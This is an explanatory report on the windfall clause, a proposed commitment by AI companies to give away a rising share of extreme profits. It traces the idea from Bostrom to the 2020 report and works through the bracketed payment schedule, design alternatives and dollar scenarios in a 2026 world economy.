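# The windfall clause: AI companies' promises to share extreme profits, and what they would pay

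## What a windfall clause is and the situation it is meant for

A windfall clause is a contractual commitment by an artificial intelligence (AI) company to give away part of its profits if they ever become extremely large relative to the world economy. The company makes this commitment before anyone knows whether such profits will ever exist. It owes little or nothing unless they do, and then it owes a share that rises with its profits. The money goes to purposes that benefit people in general.

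The windfall clause responds to the worry that AI may one day do most of the work that people now do for pay, and that the income from that work may flow to the owners of a handful of companies. Cullen O'Keefe, the policy researcher who led the main study of the proposal, said in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020) that companies exist mainly to earn returns for investors. He said the tools that societies now use to spread those returns more fairly may prove inadequate if AI becomes powerful enough.

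### The basic terms

Gross world product (GWP) is the sum of every country's annual GDP, now more than $100 trillion. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), the report that worked the idea out in detail, uses annual profits of at least 1% of GWP as a rough mark for "windfall profits". Today that means more than $1 trillion. The report uses a share of world output instead of a fixed dollar amount because the clause is meant for futures in which the economy may grow very fast, and a sum that looks enormous now could look modest in a much larger economy.

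Profit here means a company's revenue minus its costs, before income tax. A company with $100 billion in sales and $90 billion in costs has a profit of $10 billion, whatever its share price.

A company that agrees to a windfall clause is called the signatory. The distributor, the other party to the contract, receives the money and either spends it or passes it on. A payment schedule sets how much the signatory owes based on each year's profits. In the 2020 version, the rate on each extra dollar of profit rises in steps from zero to 50%. The 2020 proposal allows that a signatory could in principle be a university, a group of researchers or even a nation. It concentrates on private companies, partly because they lead the development of AI and partly because their directors owe duties to shareholders, which raises a real question about whether a very large gift would be legal.

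Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. *The Windfall Clause*, an earlier and shorter paper by the same team (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), defines a windfall in terms of it, as profits that no company could earn without fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. The team expects this definition and the 1% mark to coincide in practice, since they found no company in history whose profits had reached 1% of GWP. The 1% mark is easier to write into a contract because accountants can check whether a company has reached it.

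### From Bostrom's book to the 2020 report

The phrase comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines that far exceed human intelligence. Bostrom raises it while discussing how rival AI projects might cooperate before any of them succeeds. He proposes a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He suggests that a company could follow this principle and still run as a business by adopting a windfall clause. Profits up to a very high ceiling ("say, a trillion dollars annually") would go to shareholders and other claimants as usual. Everything above it would go to all of humanity, either in equal shares or according to some other universal moral criterion.

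Bostrom thought adoption would cost a company almost nothing, since any given company was extremely unlikely to pass the ceiling and managers and investors seldom plan around such remote outcomes. Widespread adoption would still give humanity a valuable guarantee, to the extent that people could trust the commitments. He added that states could make a similar deal, under which a country whose GDP exceeded, for example, 90% of the world total would share the excess. He expected the common good principle to start as a voluntary moral commitment and perhaps later become part of law and treaties, and he accepted that someone would have to turn it into specific requirements that outsiders could verify.

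Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, liked the idea of a windfall clause but hesitated for some years over whether directors could lawfully sign one, O'Keefe recalled in the Future of Life Institute interview. O'Keefe took up that question as an intern there in the summer of 2018, concluded that they could, and then widened the project. The short paper appeared in December 2019. The full report, by O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel, Carrick Flynn, Jade Leung and Allan Dafoe, followed in 2020 from the institute's Centre for the Governance of AI. By then O'Keefe worked at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. Readers may want to bear in mind that OpenAI helped fund the report and was also an obvious candidate to sign.

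The report replaces the dollar ceiling in Bostrom's sketch with a share of gross world product (GWP). Companies would also give up only part of their profits above that threshold, whereas Bostrom asked for all of them. A company at Bostrom's ceiling could earn nothing more for its shareholders, so it would have a strong incentive to stop growing or hide its income. O'Keefe and colleagues require the clause to be designed so that a signatory is always better off with higher profits.

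### Four public reasons

O'Keefe and colleagues give four reasons why society might want such a clause, starting with job losses. Past technologies destroyed some kinds of work, but people found new uses for human labour, and lasting mass unemployment did not follow. Whether AI follows that pattern depends on how easily employers can replace human work with machine work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of the two kinds of work changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is below one, people and machines complement each other, and wages rise even as automation spreads. If it is above one, employers can shift away from human work, and the share of income that goes to wages falls.

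In the extreme case, the authors distinguish "unemployability" from unemployment. People would lack work because machines outperformed them at every productive task, and retraining would not help if machines had learned the new skill by the time the worker had. Poorer countries could also lose the chance to industrialise by offering cheap labour. The authors note that experts disagree about all of this, but their case needs only a real chance that AI will do serious and lasting damage to employment. The money could then pay for retraining or, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggested in 2019, for useful activities that the market doesn't pay for, such as community service.

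Concentrated wealth is a separate problem that could arise even if most people kept their jobs. Automation tends to move income from workers to the owners of capital, who are already few. AI may also favour very large companies. Serving one more customer costs little, which gives the biggest supplier an advantage. If a system can apply what it learns in one field to another, a company active in many fields also gets more out of its data than a specialist does. The report also notes that if skills transfer poorly between fields, the result could be many separate monopolies instead of one giant company. Stricter privacy law, or learning methods that need less data, could weaken the advantage of size.

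The authors object to extreme inequality on several grounds. Many people think it wrong in itself. An extra dollar also does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and great wealth can buy lasting political influence. In the Future of Life Institute interview, O'Keefe emphasised inequality between nations, because the leading companies are in a few countries and few people even there are large shareholders. The interviewer suggested that a similar arrangement during the industrial revolution might have left much of the world better off. O'Keefe agreed, reasoning that people who did not know whether they would be born in an early or a late industrialising country would probably have chosen to spread the gains more evenly.

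A windfall clause is meant to smooth the transition to an economy changed by AI. Rapid economic upheaval can happen faster than institutions adapt, leading governments to rush through bad rules and weakening old agreements between countries. Payments from the clause would act as a kind of insurance for people whose skills had lost their value. The authors argue that people who expect to share in the gains have less reason to support drastic and destabilising responses, and that the same may hold for governments that fear their industries will lose out. Negotiating the clause would also let societies discuss how to divide the gains while conditions are calm, before some parties have become far richer and others resentful.

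The remaining reason is to set norms. Many AI companies have published ethical principles, some of which critics have dismissed as "ethics washing". A contract is harder to dismiss because outsiders can hold the company to it. O'Keefe said in the interview that a clause would let people test a company's professed commitment to the common good.

These reasons do not all support the clause equally well. The clause could begin to set a norm on the day a company signs, but it helps displaced workers only if a signatory earns a windfall, and automation could destroy many jobs without that happening. If dozens of competing companies sold AI services at low prices, workers might lose their livelihoods while customers collected most of the gain, no company's profits came near 1% of GWP, and no windfall clause paid anything. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this and say that job losses without windfall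 profits would call for other measures. The clause is therefore best understood as insurance against concentrated profits, which covers unemployment only when the two occur together.

The argument from norms also has a weakness. *The Windfall Clause* calls the clause a "costly signal" of good intentions, but also argues that companies can afford to sign because the expected cost is low. The lower that cost, the less signing helps to distinguish sincere companies from insincere ones. Unlike a statement of principles, though, the clause still binds both.

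### Why the promise comes early and carries a condition

The low expected cost explains much of the design. A one-in-a-hundred chance of owing $100 billion has an average cost of $1 billion across the possible outcomes, and less in today's money if the payment is decades away. A company can weigh that against benefits that start at once, such as goodwill among staff and the public. O'Keefe and colleagues describe the project as time-sensitive because, as a company's prospect of windfall profits becomes clearer, the clause becomes more expensive for it and its willingness to sign should fall.

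Bostrom had made a related point about fairness. While nobody knows which project will win, each has a selfish reason to agree that the winner should share. Once a front-runner emerges, it has less of this reason to agree, though its agreement matters most. A company that had already earned a windfall would also have enormous resources to resist any attempt to make it share.

The condition also avoids the need for a forecast, which a promise of a fixed sum would have required. In 2020 O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that economists had written very little about the most powerful forms of AI and that nobody had a good idea how much wealth they would create. Because the payments scale with profits, a company would owe a great deal if the most dramatic predictions came true and almost nothing if they failed. The 2020 schedule does include small payments as profits approach the windfall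 line, because O'Keefe and colleagues wanted signatories and distributors to gain practice while the stakes were low. A record of small payments would also make it harder for a company to argue later that it had never meant to be bound.

### What the authors did not claim

The 2020 report is tentative about the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a windfall as "unlikely, but not implausible". They offer their payment schedule as an illustration to be improved on, and warn readers not to take it as a firm proposal. They are "not very confident" that, all things considered, companies ought to adopt the clause. They thought it promising enough to investigate, and believed that a public discussion would be worth having even if the clause were rejected.

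O'Keefe and colleagues did not offer the clause as a replacement for government action. They call themselves "thoroughly supportive of public solutions", and in the 2019 paper they concede that taxation might be preferable overall. Their argument for the clause was largely practical. It requires the agreement of individual companies rather than the political majority needed for a major tax reform, and a private contract can probably send money across borders more easily than a national treasury. They also largely set aside the question of who should control advanced AI. A signatory would share its profits but keep its technology and whatever power comes with it.

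### Why the question is livelier in 2026

When the report came out, the companies that now lead AI development were far from the scale it describes. Their profits still are, but investors now value them among the largest companies in the world. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026. It was valued at about $2 trillion when trading opened (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*) and $1.3 trillion at the close (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). OpenAI remains private. Its last completed funding round as of June valued it at $852 billion (Mawson, 2026, *Anthropic races ahead of OpenAI to listing line*).

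A company can have a high valuation without a windfall, because its valuation reflects what investors expect it to earn over all future years, while the 1% mark refers to more than $1 trillion of profit in one year. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI, with operating losses at both. Four quarters like Anthropic's would bring in $68 billion, which is less than a tenth of the windfall level even if all of it were profit. If investors firmly expected a company to earn $1 trillion every year, it would sell for much more than $2 trillion, so investors paying these prices see a windfall as a possibility at most.

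They do suggest that the possibility is less remote than it was in 2020. By the authors' own reasoning, that makes the clause harder to adopt, because it is cheapest to sign when a windfall looks far-fetched and grows more expensive as a company's prospects improve. Anthropic would now also have to justify it to public shareholders. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, report that both companies have begun to outline ways of sharing AI wealth with the public but have not settled how those plans would work or who would choose the beneficiaries.

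## How the payment schedule turns profits into a sum owed

The payment schedule in the 2020 report works much like an income tax. O'Keefe and colleagues divide a company's annual profits into brackets and set a higher rate for each successive bracket. Unlike tax brackets, theirs are defined as percentages of gross world product (GWP), so the dollar boundaries move every year with the world economy.

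### The brackets and the formula

Let p be a company's pre-tax profits in one year as a percentage of that year's GWP. A company with $2 trillion in profits in a $100 trillion world economy has p = 2. The last column of the table gives the sum a company owes, again as a percentage of GWP.

| Profits (p, in % of GWP) | Rate on each further dollar | Sum owed (in % of GWP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0% | 0 |
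| 0.1 to 1 | 1% | 0.01 × (p − 0.1) |
| 1 to 10 | 20% | 0.009 + 0.2 × (p − 1) |
| 10 to 100 | 50% | 1.809 + 0.5 × (p − 10) |

Each formula starts from the amount owed at the top of the bracket below. A company at p = 1 has filled the 1% bracket, which is 0.9 percentage points wide, so it owes 0.009% of GWP. At p = 10, it also owes 20% of the next nine points, which brings the total to 1.809% of GWP.

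O'Keefe and colleagues work through a case set in 2060, in which a signatory earns $5 trillion from AI and GWP is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. They chose the date because AI researchers in a survey had given 2061 as their median forecast for machines outperforming people at all economically relevant tasks. The GWP figure is an OECD forecast, and the profit figure is there only for ease of illustration. The profits come to about 1.87% of GWP (the report prints 1.8%), and the company owes:

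- nothing on the first $268 billion, which is 0.1% of GWP;
- 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion;
- 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion.

The company owes a total of $488.12 billion, about 95% of it from the 20% bracket, and keeps just over $4.5 trillion before tax. A quicker way to calculate the total for any company in that bracket is to take a fifth of its profits and subtract 0.191% of GWP, which here means $1 trillion minus $511.88 billion.

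The company in this example pays 20 cents on its last dollar of profit but less than 10 cents per dollar overall. This gap between the marginal and average rates is widest just above a boundary. At p = 1, a company owes 0.9% of its profits, although the next dollar will cost it 20 cents. The average rate rises to 10.45% at p = 2 and 18.1% at p = 10, where the marginal rate jumps to 50%. The average rate never reaches 50%, since even a company whose profits equalled the whole of GWP would owe 46.8% of them.

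### What each feature is for

Before sketching this schedule, O'Keefe and colleagues listed six aims for any schedule: transparency, scale-sensitivity, adequacy, small payments before a windfall, incentive alignment and competitiveness.

Transparency means that outsiders can easily tell what a company owes and whether it has paid. The schedule borrows the familiar form of tax brackets for this reason. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that the team weighed several designs and chose a simple one, partly so that people other than the signatories could understand the contract. Clear terms also make costly disputes less likely and improve the chances that a court will enforce the promise.

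The schedule needs only two numbers, profits and GWP, and people could argue about either. *The Windfall Clause* suggests that the contract name a body such as the World Bank and use its GWP estimates. The choice of body would have little effect on the payment. In the 20% bracket, a $1 trillion difference in GWP changes the payment by $1.91 billion, while the same difference in profits changes it by $200 billion.

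The profit figure therefore needs more protection, above all against being split between companies. Because the rates rise with profits, two sister companies that each earned 1% of GWP would owe 0.018% of GWP between them, while a single company that earned 2% would owe 0.209%, more than eleven times as much. O'Keefe and colleagues would apply the schedule to consolidated profits, which combine a parent company's profits with those of its subsidiaries, and the contract could also cover affiliates by name. Consolidation would not stop a signatory from owing less by spreading its profits evenly over the years. A company that earned 2% of GWP in one year and nothing in the next would also owe more than eleven times as much as one that earned 1% in both, and the report's schedule has no averaging rule to prevent this.

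The clause measures profits against GWP to make payments scale-sensitive, and this greatly affects the sum owed. The $488 billion example uses an ordinary growth forecast, with the stated assumption that it would hold even if advanced AI arrived by 2060. If AI had instead doubled the world economy to $536 trillion, the same $5 trillion would be only 0.93% of GWP. All of it would fall in the two lowest brackets, and the company would owe $44.64 billion.

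That result makes it harder to achieve adequacy, the aim that payments be large enough to make a real difference to the problems that motivate the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues note that $488 billion is more than Americans gave to charity in 2018 and about a tenth of the US federal budget for 2019. In the doubled economy the payment shrinks by more than nine-tenths, although just as many workers might be displaced. O'Keefe and colleagues would presumably reply that the profits are then less of a windfall, and that a richer world has more money for its problems from other sources. That is reasonable if governments can tax the rest of the growth, but less so for countries that get little of it.

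The 1% bracket exists to produce small payments before a windfall. Its rate is close to the share of pre-tax earnings that a typical Fortune 500 company already gives away. Early payments would give both sides practice and push the distributor to settle its procedures while little money is at stake, when the parties are more likely to argue about the merits than about their own interests. By the report's figures, the only company in this bracket in 2018 was the oil producer Saudi Aramco, which had profits of $111 billion, or 0.129% of GWP, and would have owed about $250 million. O'Keefe and colleagues think it unlikely that a company's profits would jump straight from the 0% bracket to the 20% one. If AI profits grew tenfold within a year or two, though, the practice period would be very short.

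Incentive alignment requires that a signatory never gain by earning less. The schedule meets this requirement by applying the 20% rate only to profits above 1% of GWP, so an extra dollar of profit never adds more than a dollar to the bill. If the rate instead applied to all of a company's profits once they passed that line, a company at the line in the 2060 example would see its bill jump from $24 billion to $536 billion. It would be better off stopping there unless it could earn more than about $3.32 trillion, and it might hold its profits down by making capital investments it did not need.

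A company's incentive to hide an additional dollar of profit jumps when its profits reach 1% of GWP. Just below that line it saves one cent for each dollar it hides, and just above the line it saves 20 cents. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that the incentive to keep profits artificially low never rises suddenly, but this is true of the total bill, not of the next dollar.

The remaining aim is competitiveness. Signing should not put a company at a serious disadvantage against rivals that have not signed. It should also leave the company enough money to reinvest, since a company of this size would account for a significant part of the world economy. The high thresholds and the rates both serve this aim. The 20% rate is slightly below the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%. The 50% rate applies only when a company is so large that rivals could hardly matter. Even with an unusually high profit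 margin of 20%, a company with profits of 10% of GWP would have sales equal to half of GWP.

### Where the aims conflict

A schedule that raises more for the public also gives a signatory more to gain by escaping it. In a 2020 critique, later published as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike imagines a signatory with $11 trillion in annual profits. He argues that it would be rational for the company to spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to get out of the clause for that one year. His figures suit a clause like Bostrom's, which takes everything above $1 trillion. Under the 2020 schedule, with gross world product at $268 trillion, the same company would owe about $1.7 trillion. Lower rates reduce the incentive to find a loophole, but they do so by reducing the payment, and a company that owed $1.7 trillion would still have reason to spend heavily on lawyers.

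Adequacy also conflicts with competitiveness. Several studies have found that higher corporate taxes reduce investment, although economists dispute the size of the effect. O'Keefe and colleagues expect large payments under the clause to have similar results, but argue that a company earning more than 1% of GWP is by definition extremely competitive and could still invest enormous sums. That applies only to companies that have already earned a windfall. Investors choose between companies long before then, and they could favor those that have not signed, which can offer them a larger share of any windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern, and say that if a clause would unavoidably create perverse incentives, it may not be worth pursuing.

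The conflict looks different if every serious competitor signs. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explores that case with a game-theory model of companies racing to build transformative AI. Safety work slows a company down, so each is tempted to skimp on it, and if the winner has skimped, a disaster may destroy the gains for everybody. How much a company minds a rival's victory is rated from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as disaster). The same scale is used for how much it minds the winnings being donated to good causes.

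If the winner has to give away part of the prize, a company gives up less by losing the race, so it has less reason to cut corners. In the researchers' main example, two companies each score a rival's victory at 0.5. Both expect to do better by pledging the entire windfall than by having no clause, as long as they score the donation at about 0.4 or lower. The lower risk of disaster more than makes up for the lost profits.

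On this account, a very demanding clause can be in the companies' own interest, but this result depends on strong assumptions. The model assumes that the clause takes effect only if all competitors join, and that no company can earn a windfall without risking disaster. It also uses a single flat share instead of brackets and leaves out investors who could move their money elsewhere. The model gives a reason to seek commitments from all the leading companies together, but it does not show whether 20% is the right rate.

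The small early payments create a milder conflict. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that these payments may make companies less willing to sign, because a company is far more likely to earn 0.1% of GWP than 1%.

### Other ways to set the sum

The easiest change to the schedule is to move its thresholds and rates. In *The Intelligence Dividend*, Valenti proposes that payments begin when a company's profits reach 0.25% of GWP, with the rate rising to 25% above 1% of GWP. Companies would start paying later than under the 2020 schedule and then face a higher rate, but the top rate would be 25% instead of 50%. Valenti, a product manager who says he is not an economist, is unsure about the numbers. He is more confident that they should apply to total profits, as in the 2020 schedule, because this avoids arguments over which profits come from AI.

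**Fixed dollar thresholds.** Bostrom's trillion-dollar ceiling is simpler still, because nobody has to estimate GWP. But growth and inflation would steadily shrink it as a share of GWP. In the $268 trillion economy of the 2060 example, it would be only 0.37%. The clause would then apply to companies that were merely very successful, which would raise more money but make signing less attractive.

By early 2020 O'Keefe had come to think that a company's market value might be a better basis for the payments than its profits. He told the Future of Life Institute that a company can easily push down its profits by spending more or moving money around. It has much less reason to push down its share price, because that would anger its shareholders.

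If the schedule were based on market value, a company could owe money when it had no profits to pay with. Anthropic, for instance, went public at a very high valuation while still making operating losses. Share prices can also swing widely within a day, so the schedule would need an averaging period. It would also need another way to value companies such as OpenAI whose shares do not trade on an exchange.

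The marginal rate could rise along a smooth curve instead of in steps. This would remove the jump from one cent to 20 cents in the reward for hiding a dollar, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that fewer people would be able to follow the calculation. Adding more brackets with smaller steps would achieve most of the same effect and keep the table readable.

The same clause has a higher expected cost for a company that is more likely to earn a windfall, so the authors suggest that such a company might reasonably promise less. If one company had a 1% chance of owing $488 billion and another had a 10% chance, the contract would have to cut the second company's payment to about $49 billion to give them the same expected cost. That may persuade a front-runner to sign, but the public would receive the least from the company most likely to earn a windfall. Somebody would also have to estimate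 the odds, and a company negotiating for easier terms would have an incentive to exaggerate its prospects.

The model by Bova and colleagues gives a different reason to adjust the terms. If companies agree on a clause before anyone knows who is ahead, only a pledge of the whole windfall guarantees full safety in every case, and this will often be more than is needed. Once they know who leads, they can fit the pledge to the size of the lead. For example, a leader might score donations at 0.4 and, without a clause, do enough safety work for a 50% chance of avoiding disaster. By the model's formula, a pledge of 62.5% is just enough to make full safety its best choice. If its lead were large enough that it would have chosen an 80% chance without a clause, a pledge of 29% would be enough. These figures cover only safety, so they do not show whether 29% would be enough to help people who had lost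 their work.

Instead of paying cash, the company could issue new shares to a nonprofit once its profits or market value passed a set level. To transfer a tenth of its future profits, it would issue one new share for every nine existing ones. It could also give the nonprofit contingent convertible bonds in advance. These turn into shares when a stated event occurs, in this case a windfall.

O'Keefe and colleagues favour this option as a way to keep investors from moving to companies that have not signed. A signatory that needed capital could sell new preferred shares, whose owners would have a claim on windfall profits ahead of the nonprofit, so they would have little to fear from the clause. But the more preferred shares the company sold, the less would remain for the nonprofit and everyone else ranked below them. After the transfer, the nonprofit's portion would also no longer depend on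 GWP. It would keep its tenth of the profits whether they later grew to 10% of GWP or fell to almost nothing.

The legal work is also harder. The company might have to amend its charter to create new classes of stock. Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must seek the best price when control of a company changes hands, so a court there would probably examine the arrangement more strictly if the bonds could transfer control. Non-voting shares would avoid this problem. Directors would still owe the nonprofit the duties they owe to shareholders, which may help with enforcement.

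The company could cap the total dividends that any one share may ever earn and pay the excess to the distributor. OpenAI adopted a related model when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. A per-share cap addresses inequality between individuals more directly, because it limits how much a few lucky early shareholders can make. But shareholders who reached the cap would receive no further dividends, and it is unclear why they would then care whether the company did well. The company could also delay payments to the distributor by keeping its profits instead of paying dividends.

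A cap also protects the public only as long as the company doesn't change it. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* quotes a 2023 report in *The Economist* that a rule change would let OpenAI's cap rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, the cap would more than double in four years.

**An allowance for tax.** A signatory would also owe corporate income tax on the same profits. O'Keefe and colleagues left tax out of their schedule because of its complexity, but they think a final version may have to allow for it. At the US federal rate of 21%, with no deduction for payments under the clause, a company would keep 59 cents of each further dollar in the 20% bracket and 29 cents in the 50% bracket. It would still gain by earning more, but much less than under the schedule alone. Deducting the payments as charitable gifts would reduce the tax, but the report puts the limit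 on such deductions at 10% of a company's taxable income. If taxable income were close to reported profits, the payments would exceed that limit once profits passed about 1.9% of GWP.

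## What the clause would pay under different profit scenarios

Converting the schedule into dollars requires a figure for gross world product (GWP). The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) October 2026 forecasts put this year's GWP at just over $128 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). With that figure, a company starts to owe money when its annual profits pass $128 billion. The 20% rate begins at $1.28 trillion and the 50% rate at $12.8 trillion.

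The IMF's forecast of world GDP for 2026 rose from $123.6 trillion in its *Statistical Appendix* (2025) to $126.3 trillion in the April edition of the *Statistical Appendix* (2026). The full revision, from $123.6 trillion to $128 trillion, lowers the payment of a company in the 20% bracket by about $8 billion if its dollar profit stays the same. For 2025, the World Bank's figure of $118.4 trillion, from FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World*, is within 0.2% of the IMF's.

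A contract would need to specify how to convert national currencies, because the choice can more than triple the payment. The figures above use market exchange rates. Economists also compare countries at purchasing power parity, which values the same goods at the same price everywhere and so makes poorer economies look larger. In April the IMF put world output for 2026 at $126.3 trillion at market rates and $222.8 trillion at purchasing power parity. A company with $2.5 trillion in profits would owe about $259 billion if the contract used market rates and about $75 billion if it used purchasing power parity. O'Keefe and colleagues do not discuss the choice, but they seem to use market rates. Their figures for Saudi Aramco imply a world economy of about $86 trillion in 2018, and the IMF's figures for that year are $87 trillion at market rates and $133 trillion at purchasing power parity.

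### What one company would owe

The table applies the 2020 schedule to one signatory in a $128 trillion economy. The last column shows the payment per person, using the world population of 8.2 billion given in World Report Now's *GDP by country*.

| Profits (% of GWP) | Profits in dollars | Annual payment | Average rate | Payment per person on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $128 billion | $0 | 0% | $0 |
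| 0.5 | $640 billion | $5.1 billion | 0.8% | $0.62 |
| 1 | $1.28 trillion | $11.5 billion | 0.9% | $1.40 |
| 2 | $2.56 trillion | $268 billion | 10.5% | $33 |
| 5 | $6.4 trillion | $1.04 trillion | 16.2% | $126 |
| 10 | $12.8 trillion | $2.32 trillion | 18.1% | $282 |
| 20 | $25.6 trillion | $8.72 trillion | 34.0% | $1,063 |

The rows are not equally likely, and the bottom ones are hard to imagine. A company with profits of 20% of GWP, or $25.6 trillion, would earn more than China's GDP, which Voronoi puts at $21.55 trillion. Holding GWP at $128 trillion is also unrealistic at that scale. If the $25.6 trillion came entirely from new output, GWP would rise to $153.6 trillion, the company's share would fall to about 17%, and it would owe $7.9 trillion instead of $8.7 trillion. The same correction in the 5% row reduces the payment by only about 1%.

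A company owes little when it first reaches the windfall line. With $1.28 trillion in profits, it gives away $11.5 billion. This is a huge gift by the standards of corporate charity, about 26 times the $446.7 million that O'Keefe and colleagues report for the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences. But it is very small compared with the problems that motivate the clause. If AI had put 100 million people out of work, it would come to $115 for each of them.

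The payment rises steeply once a company's profits pass 1% of gross world product (GWP). A company at that level needs only 4.5% more profit to double what it owes. At 1.5% of GWP it owes $140 billion, but it doesn't give away a tenth of its profits until they reach nearly 2% of GWP.

Payments would also fall much faster than profits. If a company's profits fell from 2% of GWP to 1%, its payment would fall by 96%, from $268 billion to $11.5 billion. A distributor that had promised people a regular income after a good year could not fund it from the next year's receipts. It would have to save much of what it received in good years, so the sums in the table overstate what it could safely commit to spending each year.

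### How far the money would go

Paying everybody in the world $1 a day would cost about $3 trillion a year before administrative costs. One signatory could cover that if its profits were about 11% of GWP. Paying everybody $10 a month would cost $984 billion a year, which one signatory could cover if its profits were 4.8% of GWP. If its profits were 2% of GWP, its payment would come to $33 a person for the year, or about nine cents a day.

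If the money were divided among only the poorest tenth of humanity, about 820 million people, a company with profits of 2% of GWP would pay each person $326 a year, or 89 cents a day. A company at 5% would pay each person about $1,260 a year, or $3.46 a day.

A distributor could also invest the money and spend only the returns. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a project to design a similar fund, which would belong to all of humanity. The trust would distribute its income, starting with the most economically vulnerable people, and work towards a minimum income for everyone. An endowment would take a long time to reach that goal. If a company with profits of 5% of GWP paid in $1.04 trillion and the fund earned 4% a year after inflation, the annual income would be about $41 billion, or $5 for each person on Earth. The fund would need many such payments before it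 could support anybody who had no other income.

National funds give some sense of the scale. O'Keefe and colleagues reported in 2020 that Norway's oil fund held over $1 trillion and that all the world's sovereign wealth funds together held well over $8 trillion. A company with profits equal to 5% of GWP would owe roughly as much each year as Norway's fund then held. At 20% of GWP, it would owe more than $8 trillion a year.

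Even that would not pay for the most ambitious plans for global redistribution. *The Global Justice Platform* (Bothe, Chancel and colleagues, 2026) models a fund for climate, infrastructure, education and health, paid for by taxes on the global rich, that spends up to 8–10% of world GDP a year between 2030 and 2060. In today's economy that is $10.2 trillion to $12.8 trillion a year. A single signatory would need profits of 22% to 26% of world GDP to owe that much.

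Few published estimates of what a windfall clause would pay seem to exist. The main one is still the $488 billion in the 2020 report's illustration for 2060, and much of that sum comes from the size of the economy it assumes. A company with the same 1.87% share of a $128 trillion economy would owe about $233 billion. Later writers on the clause have been more interested in how to use the money. Basic Income Today's *How “windfall profits” from AI companies could fund a universal basic income*, for example, presents the clause as a possible source of funds for a global basic income. On the figures above, one company would have to earn several percent of GWP to fund an income of even a few dollars a week.

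### One company or several

These sums assume that a single company, which has signed the clause, earns all the profits. If several companies share the market, the total payment can be much smaller, even if all of them have signed and their combined profits are the same.

If AI profits reached 5% of gross world product (GWP), or $6.4 trillion, a single company that earned all of them would owe $1.04 trillion. If five companies each earned 1% of GWP instead, they would owe $11.5 billion apiece, or $57.6 billion in total. The single company would owe 18 times as much as the five combined. Split among 100 million displaced workers, its payment would give each about $10,400, compared with $576 from the five companies.

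The reason is that every company gets its own low-rate brackets, which save it $244 billion compared with paying a fifth of all its profits. As long as every company earns between 1% and 10% of GWP, their combined bill is a fifth of their combined profits minus $244 billion for each company, however the profits are divided. Two companies that together earn 5% of GWP owe $791 billion in total, whether each earns 2.5% or one earns 4% and the other 1%. Three companies with the same combined profits owe $547 billion, and four owe $302 billion.

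Even if AI profits reached 20% of gross world product, the total owed would still shrink as more companies split the profits. A single company would owe $8.7 trillion, while two equal companies would together owe $4.6 trillion, ten would owe $2.7 trillion and twenty would owe $230 billion.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, a critique that proposes going beyond the windfall clause, describes the 2020 proposal's driving assumption as a single firm that has invented transformative AI and remains in control of it. This slightly overstates what O'Keefe and colleagues expected, since they also considered a market dominated by a few firms and one made up of many separate monopolies, but it is close to right about when their schedule would raise large sums.

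One could defend the schedule by arguing that five competing companies are less dangerous than one giant, and that competition would pass more of the gains to customers. But this comparison holds combined profits fixed, so customers have already received any benefit from competition, and $6.4 trillion still goes to shareholders. The same investors might own large stakes in all five companies. The number of companies that earned the profits also makes little difference to someone who has lost a job to AI.

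### Adding profits together or lowering the thresholds

The 2020 schedule already combines the profits of a parent company and its subsidiaries. A contract could extend this to rivals by applying the schedule to the combined profits of all signatories and dividing the bill in proportion to their profits. The five companies that each earn 1% of GWP would then owe $1.04 trillion in total, the same as a single company with their combined profits. Each would pay $207 billion, about 16% of its profits, instead of the $11.5 billion it would owe on its own.

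Pooling removes the effect of market structure among signatories, but it makes each company's bill depend on the other signatories' profits. In the five-company example, if one company earned another dollar, it would owe about 17 cents more and the other four would owe about three cents more between them. Each new profitable signatory would also raise the rate for the existing ones. A company that would owe $11.5 billion if it signed alone but $207 billion in a pool has an obvious reason to stay out of the pool.

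A pool could also charge companies whose profits were far below a windfall. Twenty signatories with profits of 0.1% of GWP each would owe nothing separately, but together they would reach 2% of GWP and owe $268 billion, a tenth of their profits. The contract could leave out any company below 1% of GWP, but if four others were already in the pool, a company that crossed that line would have its bill jump from $11.5 billion to $207 billion. It would be better off earning slightly less, an incentive O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to avoid. Rivals that agreed on a pool might also have to satisfy competition authorities. The 2020 report notes that cooperation between competitors can attract antitrust scrutiny, although the US Federal Trade Commission has accepted that joint social responsibility efforts can add value without harming competition.

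Lowering the thresholds would still leave each company responsible only for its own profits. How well this works depends on which threshold is lowered. The table compares several designs, assuming AI profits total 5% of gross world product (GWP).

| Design | One company at 5% | Five companies at 1% | Ten companies at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 schedule | $1.04 trillion | $58 billion | $51 billion |
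| 2020 schedule, all profits pooled | $1.04 trillion | $1.04 trillion | $1.04 trillion |
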